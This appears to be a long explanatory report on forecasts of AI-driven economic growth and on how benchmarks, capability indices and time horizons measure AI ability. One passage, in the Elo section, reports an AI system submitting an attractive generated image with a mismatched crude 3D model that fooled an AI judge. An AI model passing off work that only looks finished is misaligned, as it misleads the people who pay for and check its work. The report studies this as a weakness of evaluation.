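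RAND, an American research organisation, compares a simulated "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can replace them completely. Across many runs, annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World, and the median difference is 2.6. The average is higher because a minority of runs have very large differences. RAND treats its results as an upper bound, since Agent World assumes that advanced AI is safe and that people deploy it successfully. The comparison can show what full replacement might be worth, but it can't show when the gain would arrive because it doesn't follow one economy through the transition.

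### Anthropic's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the AI company Anthropic, describes three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. The economists calculate the share of all work done with AI by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the share of the work in those tasks for which people use it. They estimate that these shares were 14% and about 10% in mid-2026, which comes to 1.4% of all work. The table shows their assumptions and results for the start of 2030.

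| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity in work done with AI | × 1.35 | × 1.57 | × 2.2 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
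| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, growth passes 15% even though AI does less than a third of all work, largely because other inputs adjust. Displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere, and firms build up 56% more capital than they would have without AI. The extra capital adds more to output than the productivity gain itself, which is about 13%. If each 1% rise in the rental price of capital brought forth 1% more capital instead of 3%, GDP would be only 21% higher than without AI. Jones and Tonetti held all other inputs fixed when they calculated that, because of weak links, infinitely productive machines in a third of the economy would raise output by only 18%.

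The results depend most on how fast people adopt AI. The extreme scenario requires the share of work done with AI to rise more than twentyfold in three and a half years. The research loop has almost no effect by 2030, when the stock of ideas is just 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, because its gains take decades to accumulate. If GDP is 5% higher, for example, the economy can fund 5% more research, which raises annual productivity growth from 1% to 1.05% at most. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and consider their estimate of the research loop's effect a likely lower bound.

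They also leave out rapid progress in robotics. Cognitive work makes up only 62% of human work in the model, so AI would eventually run out of tasks to take over, and growth would presumably slow again. The extreme scenario is therefore best read as a few years of very fast growth during a transition, not necessarily the start of a permanently faster era. An observer who saw 15% growth in 2030 could not tell from GDP alone whether it would last.

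The three paths diverge almost entirely after 2027. In *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would reveal how quickly capabilities and adoption were increasing. Both are inputs to the model and may be easier to interpret than GDP, where unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs.

### The case against double-digit growth

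The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think the capabilities explosion that AI developers predicted has already begun, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. The predictions they dispute include 10–15% a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner.

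They suggest thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates, because modest-looking rates soon add up to enormous wealth:

| Yearly growth | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 1.3 | × 1.8 |
| 4.7% | × 2 | × 4 |
| 10% | × 4.2 | × 17 |
| 16.6% | × 10 | × 100 |
| 30% | × 51 | × 2,600 |

Growth of 16.6% a year would make Americans about ten times as rich in 15 years, so someone who finds that outcome hard to believe should also doubt the growth rate. This comparison is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it can't settle whether such growth will happen, because nobody has good intuitions about an economy that can manufacture its own workers. It also applies only to growth that lasts, since a single year at 15% makes people just 15% richer.

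Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows an explosion, and that a textbook model will produce one with innocent-looking numbers. They argue that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold in practice:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting to personal services, messy jobs or goods that need scarce materials.
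- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

Anthropic's extreme scenario is a counterexample to the claim that all five are necessary, at least for a single year. In it, growth reaches 15% with hardly any contribution from research and with people still doing most of the work. For double-digit growth to last a decade or more, something would have to replace the one-off gain from adopting AI, most obviously explosive research or rapid progress in robotics.

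In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so the owners of capital receive the entire increase in GDP. For the extra output to have buyers, these owners would have to spend or invest that income, or governments would have to tax it and pass it on. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that job losses reduce spending and cause further job losses, so their model can't be used to test the assumption about buyers.

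Cyber incidents look more like occasional disasters than something that permanently slows growth. But Jones points out that weak links make an economy fragile as well as slow to speed up. If production needs every link, an attacker can do great harm by breaking one, for instance by hacking the financial system, so the damage could come long before the large gains.

History also supports the sceptics. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Several of these inventions automated parts of research, so a version of the feedback loop was already running, yet growth didn't speed up. Perhaps the economy needed a stream of great inventions just to keep growing at 2%. However,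 none of these inventions could do all the work of a person, and Jones and Tonetti's simulations show that growth can stay steady for a long time before it accelerates.

The most direct challenge, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), disputes Jones and Tonetti's assumption about the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks robots able to do general work as well as a typical person will arrive around the end of this decade, while Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. He attributes nearly all of the disagreement to this difference. Their historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that learns across many tasks. He also argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour.

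He is right that data from before general-purpose AI may be a poor guide to how fast machines will take over tasks. His claim about σ goes too far, because a scarce input such as energy limits output in the same way as scarce labour, although machines can build more power stations and can't produce more people. His date for robots is the weakest part of the case, because he extrapolates from fast progress on software and other cognitive tasks to physical work, where AI systems are much further behind, and from there to mass production within a few years. If robots do arrive on his schedule, Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5% will look much too low for the late 2030s. If they arrive ten years later, both his forecast and Amodei's will probably fail, even if AI does most desk work.

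### What experts and the public expect

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) tabulates forecasts of growth, employment and labour's share of income. Its early entries include 2023 growth forecasts of 1.5 points a year from economists at Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. According to Moll and Imas, the table shows that double-digit predictions are common among AI insiders.

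Collecting these forecasts can show where they disagree, but averaging them would mean little. The forecasters use different models, many of which share assumptions, and some forecast what AI could do while others forecast what firms will do with it. Even similar methods can give very different answers. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Aghion and Bunel, who question some of his empirical choices, estimate 0.7. Each estimate is the product of several uncertain quantities, such as how many tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each, so moderate disagreements about each quantity can produce a large disagreement about the result.

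*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from March 2026, compares answers to the same questions from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 but annual GDP growth of only 2.5%. Typical baseline forecasts from governments and private forecasters are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

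The researchers also asked what would happen if AI advanced so rapidly that it surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper. In that case, respondents expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and about 10 million fewer jobs, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). So most of the gap between economists and AI insiders would remain even if they agreed about AI's capabilities, because the economists expect something in the economy to limit AI's effects.

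This conditional question is the most informative part of the survey, because it separates beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects. But surpassing people at *many* tasks is well short of surpassing them at *every* task, and in growth theory the last few tasks may matter most, so the answers are weak evidence of what economists expect at the threshold. They also predate much of the past year's progress in AI.

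Asking people about GDP directly may produce different growth forecasts from asking them about AI. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They then used their model to calculate the growth implied by each complete set of answers. The median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, about twice what the public had forecast when researchers asked about GDP directly. Some of the difference may come from the dates and the choice of questions. The rest means either that people don't work out what their views of AI imply for the economy, or that the model overestimates the growth that would follow from those views. Results varied widely among respondents, about 30% of whom thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suited it.

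### A bet on 15% growth

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms that he and four others agreed on in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, with Ho putting up most of the larger stake.

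The terms deal with several ways GDP could mislead. Growth counts only if it takes income at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession isn't enough. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide GDP by the number of humans. But the bet uses the official chained figures, so if spending had moved to goods whose output grew slowly, MacAskill's side could lose even if machines did everything.

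At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. One side presumably thinks the chance is higher and the other thinks it is lower, so 20% is where these five people were willing to bet, not a consensus forecast. The odds may also understate how likely MacAskill's side thinks such growth is, because an extra $40,000 would matter less to someone who had already become much richer in a world with 15% growth, and nobody would collect if AI caused a catastrophe. MacAskill would give his winnings to a charity working on AI safety or related risks, so their value to him could depend on how much could still be done about those risks by then.

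The bet is also a loose test of Moll and Imas's argument. Moll would still win with double-digit growth of 12%, and the bet ends in 2033, while their claim extends to between 2036 and 2041. Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would win the bet in 2030. The scenario's 15.4% growth is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to an ordinary rise of nearly 17%, or about 16% per person.

### Interest rates

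Far more money is at stake in the bond market. People who expect to be much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to persuade them to lend. Long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should therefore be high if investors take explosive growth or extinction seriously. Economists have proposed using these rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

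In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth they expect. With impatience of 1% a year and expected growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone became certain that income would grow by 2% a year for ten years and then by 15% a year for twenty, the 30-year rate would rise from 3% to nearly 12%.

But suppose investors gave that future only a 20% chance and otherwise expected 2% growth throughout. By the same theory, the 30-year rate would rise from 3% to just 3.7%. People made rich by a boom would place little value on a bond's payout, so the bond's price today depends almost entirely on the 80% chance that the boom doesn't come. Even a 20% chance of unlimited wealth, or of extinction, would raise the rate by at most 0.74 percentage points (ln(1/0.8)/30). Government borrowing and changes in saving can easily move long-term rates by that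 much.

Moderate interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't regard an explosion as nearly certain, but poor evidence against the 20% chance at which Moll and MacAskill bet. A ten-year bond is more sensitive, with a limit of 2.2 points for the same 20% chance, but it reflects only events within the decade. A rise in rates could mean that investors expected a boom or a disaster, or that AI companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres.

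## Benchmark scores and capability indices near and above human level

Forecasts of explosive growth take AI capability as an input, and researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks. A benchmark score can jump, rise slowly or stay flat while the tested systems improve at a steady pace, because how the score changes depends on which questions the benchmark includes.

### Steady ability and S-shaped scores

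Psychologists developed item response theory to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to AI systems:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the system's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and α is its slope. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a system that can answer one needs little more ability to answer nearly all of them, so the slope is steep.

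WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. The table applies the formula to a system whose ability rises by 7 points every six months, close to the recent pace of the leading systems.

| Month | Ability | Score on WeirdML | Score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
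| 0 | 124 | 15% | 1% |
| 6 | 131 | 24% | 5% |
| 12 | 138 | 36% | 17% |
| 18 | 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 24 | 152 | 63% | 80% |
| 30 | 159 | 75% | 95% |
| 36 | 166 | 84% | 99% |

Ability rises by 7 points every six months. In the six months to month 24, the WeirdML score rises by 14 percentage points and the ARC-AGI score by 32, so someone who followed only ARC-AGI might report a breakthrough. Scores take about two and a half years to rise from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and less than one year on ARC-AGI.

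A jump in the score on one test is therefore weak evidence of a jump in ability. If ability had jumped, scores would jump on many tests at once, including the shallow ones, unless the tests were far too easy or far too hard for the systems.

### Long tasks

Scores on tasks with many steps can rise even more sharply. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right with probability *p* then completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

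| Accuracy per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 60% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

If a task takes 50 steps and any error ruins it, raising accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing the task from about 0.5% to about 61%, assuming errors are independent. On a test of single steps, the same improvement is only nine percentage points and looks like the last stretch of progress. Since customers usually pay for finished work, the system's economic value could also rise sharply.

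The table also suggests why the jump might not show up in economic statistics. Tasks of 5, 50 and 500 steps become feasible at different times, so the gains are spread out in an economy that contains all three. The assumption that any mistake makes the whole task fail also exaggerates the jump. An agent that makes mistakes on 10% of its steps but corrects half of them in time succeeds on 8% of 50-step tasks instead of 0.5%.

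### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sharp curves of this kind in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, got almost no arithmetic problems right until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved abruptly.

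In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the apparently sudden appearance of abilities in larger models to how tests are scored. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, raising the accuracy per digit from 50% to 90% lifts the score from 3% to 59%. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which gave either full credit or none.

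Later work supports neither side completely. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Schaeffer and different co-authors found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one.

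The scoring rule explains a lot of the sharpness, but probably not all of it. All-or-nothing scoring is still reasonable, because an accountant can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct. A smooth rise in accuracy per digit helps a forecaster only if the forecaster also knows how many digits the job requires.

### Human level and the ceiling

The formula for the expected score has no term for human level. Researchers could add a person as one more test-taker, and the curve for AI systems would pass that person's ability without a kink. People also have no single place on such a scale, because most find abstract visual puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems have shown the opposite pattern.

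Human level can still matter indirectly. Systems that learn by imitating people might improve more slowly once they run out of better examples to imitate. Test writers also usually need to know the answers, so few tests contain questions that the best experts can't solve. The highest ability a test can measure therefore tends to be near expert level.

FrontierMath, a collection of original problems by professional mathematicians, went through the whole curve in little more than a year. The problems in its hardest part, Tier 4, can take a specialist days or weeks. The best system scored about 5% when Tier 4 was launched in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 97.6% in September 2026. The makers of the test then declared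 the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

| System | Released | Tier 4 score | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | by July 2025 | about 5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | 0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 87.8% (revised test) | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% (revised test) | 41 |

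The last column is the best guide to the pace of progress, because in item response theory a steady rise in ability multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by a constant factor in each period. This ratio doubled roughly every two months from July to October 2025, and every two and a half months from then until March 2026. Had it kept doubling every two and a half months, the score would have reached about 76% by September 2026. Much of the apparent surge in 2026 therefore comes from steady progress through the steep part of the curve that relates ability to score.

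The rest may reflect faster progress, a change in the test, or both. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. The real effect was presumably smaller, but scores from before and after the revision aren't directly comparable.

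OpenAI paid for the test and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems in Tier 4, which might have given its models an advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro's results show no sign of one. The model solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not see.

A score of 97.6% is 40 right answers out of 41, so even a vastly better system could gain only one more problem. New questions can reveal differences that the old ones hid. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a new version that uses only flaws from June to August 2026, the scores were 39% and 5.5%. The older flaws may also have been easier because they were in the models' training data, so the size of the ceiling effect is uncertain.

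Scores close to the ceiling also depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar puzzle games when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With OpenAI's software, which preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning, the model scored 99.9%. This gap comes from the software, not the model's training, and is larger than the difference between many generations of models.

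### Joining many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling of any one test by linking easy tests to hard ones. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1, and one system scores 50% on the old test and 10% on the new one. By the formula, the new test is ln(9)/0.1 ≈ 22 points harder. If a later system scores 50% on the new test, it must be 22 points more capable than the first one, even if nobody has tried it on the old test.

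The index does this for all systems and tests at once. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores to estimate the abilities of 179 systems and the difficulties and slopes of 38 tests. Their calculation did not use release dates or computing power, yet the estimated abilities of the leading systems rose in nearly a straight line over time. Only differences on the scale are meaningful. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

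The method assumes that a single number can describe a system's ability, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. For example, Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on the image test. The single number still predicts most scores fairly well. It becomes misleading if progress is very uneven, because a large gain in mathematics and no gain in office work would appear as moderate overall progress.

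#### Whether the trend has bent

The index's growth has probably sped up once, in 2024. That September, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without this ability has risen by 6, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data from four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so it is unclear whether progress changed pace abruptly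 or gradually. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. They are related measures of similar skills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

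The arrival of reasoning models also produced a small one-time jump in scores. In Epoch AI's data, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, up from the record of 130 set three months earlier. At the older pace of 6 points a year, that gain equals 1.1 years of progress. By AI Impacts' formula, this is a discontinuity of about 0.9 years, far below the ten-year mark. The change in pace mattered more because it adds 8 points every year.

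The index may have begun rising faster again in 2026. Globaïa, which charts the index, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June, and five months at the usual pace would have taken the record to about 168. The extra 6 points equal about five months of progress at that pace. However, Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever it adds tests and systems. GPT-4 scores 122 on Globaïa's chart but 126 in Epoch AI's figures from the summer, so a difference of a few points is too small to establish a new trend.

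#### Beyond questions that people can answer

Epoch AI's capability index needs tests that the leading systems partly fail. Epoch AI includes a system only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a general superintelligence that answered every question correctly would have no index score.

Loosening this rule would not help much, because a perfect result is consistent with any sufficiently high ability. Ability is also hard to estimate from a nearly perfect result. On a test with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99% implies an ability 22 points above the test's difficulty, and 99.9% implies 33 points. One ambiguous question in a hundred could account for this difference, which corresponds to more than nine months of progress at the current pace.

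To extend the scale past human ability, researchers would need questions that no person can answer but whose answers people can check. Today's systems would also have to answer some of them, since a test that every system fails can't be linked to the others. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the hardest tests are already somewhat too high, because most of the scores come from the flat bottom of the curve.

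### Tests built from paid work

An index of test questions has no direct connection to the economy. *GDPval* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to create that connection using work from 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for a medical-equipment client, and each takes an expert seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, another expert then compares the AI system's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which.

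*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the best score in February 2026 as 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that it was 84.9% by April. OpenAI left the test out of its results tables for GPT-6 Astra. A system exactly as good as the professionals would win as often as it lost, so the best systems had passed that point by February, but the economy showed no sign of it.

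A 100% win rate would mean that the judges preferred the machine's work every time, but it would not measure by how much. It may also be impossible to reach, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work. Even then, the machine would have beaten only one competent professional per task, whereas general superintelligence requires beating the best.

GDPval tasks are more clearly defined than real jobs. Each one comes with complete instructions and the necessary files, and the system gets a single try. Brand and Burnham point out that real workers have to find out what a client wants, respond to feedback and keep track of company policies. They expect AI systems that score highly to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. This is a reasonable reading of the test, but if AI systems learned to plan and check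 too, GDPval scores would not reflect it.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder and more realistic benchmark. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, from product animations to floor plans, totaling more than 6,000 hours of work. Human judges decide whether the AI system's result is at least as good as the freelancer's, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

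The highest share of freelance jobs completed by an AI agent rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than eight months, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the higher figure at 16.1%. Claude Fable 5 holds the latest record, with nearly twice the score of Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the improvement came from better tools. The newer systems could spend up to 24 hours on a project, and a second AI agent criticised their drafts.

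The ratio of passes to failures grew about sevenfold in those months, so it doubled roughly every three months. If it kept doubling at that rate, the automation rate would go from 16% to about 75% in another year. This would look like a sudden takeover of freelance work, even though the ratio would still be growing at the same rate. The extrapolation is fragile because nobody knows how much harder the remaining projects are.

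The value of a given automation rate depends on cost. Clients had paid about $600 per project on average, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150. If every attempt used the full budget, each successful project would cost about $950 at a success rate of 15.8%, including the cost of failed attempts. At 25%, the cost would equal the human price, and at 100% it would be a quarter of that price. These estimates leave out the cost of checking the work, but they suggest that a client might gain nothing from the system at one score and save a lot of money two generations later.

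The designers selected only projects that people can do remotely and that judges can assess by looking or listening. Even a 100% automation rate would therefore show only that machines match ordinary professionals on self-contained commissions. It would leave physical work, long-term responsibility for a client and the best human work untested.

### Ranking systems above every human

GDPval's designers anticipated the ceiling and suggested replacing the human professional with stronger and stronger AI systems. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* does something similar by comparing AI systems directly and giving each an Elo rating, the type of score that chess players use. The expected share of wins for a system rated *d* points above its rival is

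1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

This is the formula of item response theory, with the rival's ability in place of the test's difficulty. Because the rivals improve too, the scale has no ceiling. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, 9 more than its closest rival, so it should win about 51% of their direct comparisons. With a lead of 400 points, it would be expected to win about 91%.

Elo ratings reflect how often a system wins, not how much better its work is. Except in games like chess, where the rules decide the winner, they also require a judge who can recognise better work. Judging legal advice, for example, requires understanding the law. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier systems. On two newer systems, its verdicts gave automation rates of 17.9% and 18.8%, while human judges found 6.3% and 8.3%. One system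 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it, and a judge had to open the model to see the mismatch.

The AI judge still put the systems in nearly the right order, so it could be used for rankings but not for absolute scores. Human judges could face the same problem with systems far above their own level, since they might prefer work that only looks better.

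Speed and cost still distinguish systems that have all reached full marks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a computer-use test, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and also scored higher. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize counted the moves each player needed, and the model used fewer than the median human on 96% of the levels. Such measures can improve by factors of ten long after accuracy reaches 100%. Price is less reliable than speed because a company can cut a price without improving anything.

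Some mathematical records can serve as tests with no human ceiling. Mathematicians have long tried to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within a fixed distance of each other. The smallest proven distance fell from 70 million to 246 within about a year in 2013 and 2014, then stayed there for more than a decade until Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. At the pace of the preceding decade, that last step would have taken at least 90 years, which would make it a substantial discontinuity. But this record never had a steady trend, and records in pure mathematics tend to move in bursts with or without AI.

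### Open problems

Unsolved math problems are well suited to testing systems better than any human, because no one has solved them and a proof can be checked once it exists. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 such problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose for their importance and difficulty from the 652 posed by Paul Erdős that were still open. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

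GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other systems solved none, so the test cannot rank the other four, a weakness of any test this hard. Astra solved three more problems in extra attempts with larger budgets. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Most of the money went on problems Astra never solved, because nobody could tell beforehand which ones it would solve.

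Requiring Lean makes the results trustworthy but also adds a second task. After an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A system could therefore be better at mathematics than its score suggests.

OpenAI's October 2026 release was a much larger test of the same kind. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), adds that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt.

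The newer model's raw score of 372 out of 4,000, or 9.3%, isn't directly comparable with Astra's 3% on Bloom's list, so the threefold gap doesn't mean the newer model is three times as good. Bloom picked problems for their importance and difficulty, the larger set was selected differently, and OpenAI's count includes partial progress. Putting the two results on one scale would require systems that have tried both sets.

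Later models also can't be scored on the same terms. Suppose a better model could make progress on 15% of the original 4,000 problems, or 600, including all 372 from October. Since those results are now public, researchers would probably test it on the remaining 3,628 problems, and it would make progress on 228 of them. Its score would be 6.3%, lower than its predecessor's, even though it was more capable. To avoid this, researchers could keep old systems and run them on each new set of problems, or keep some of the solutions secret.

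Counting solved problems over time has a different flaw. A chart of problems solved by AI each month would show an enormous step in October 2026, but only because OpenAI published everything at once. If the company had posted each result when the model found it, the chart would show a steeper slope instead. The count also depends on how many problems a company can afford to try, and no human mathematician could work through 4,000 problems.

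Weighting open problems by importance would make a count of solved ones more meaningful. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a list of open problems with grades such as "major advance" and "breakthrough", though mathematicians will disagree about individual grades. Many open problems are unsolved mainly because few people have tried them, so solving one doesn't prove superhuman ability. Solving a problem that generations of specialists failed to solve is much better evidence.

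Checking could become the bottleneck. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, which leaves roughly 400 for people to read. Lean could eventually do all of this checking in mathematics. There is no equivalent for a company plan or a theory of history, so a system could be far better than every human at such work and still have no score that shows it.

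## Time horizons when AI can do tasks of any length

METR developed the time horizon partly because AI systems were reaching the maximum scores on ordinary benchmarks so quickly. A horizon is a length of human working time, which has no upper limit, so it can keep growing after a system has full marks on every fixed test. For the same reason, it can become infinite, which some forecasters expect to happen around the time AGI arrives.

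### From human times to a horizon

METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. In the original set, picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a trading program run 30 times faster takes eight hours. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a computer scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR sets a pass mark at about the human level for tasks where partial success is possible.

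Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^β)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve of item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, an agent's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, and both grow at almost the same pace. If the ratio is five, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has these chances:

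| Task length | 5 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

A task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. The horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. Contractors who fixed problems in some of METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers took to fix the same problems. An agent with a horizon of five hours in contractor time might therefore have a horizon of 17 to 60 minutes in maintainer time.

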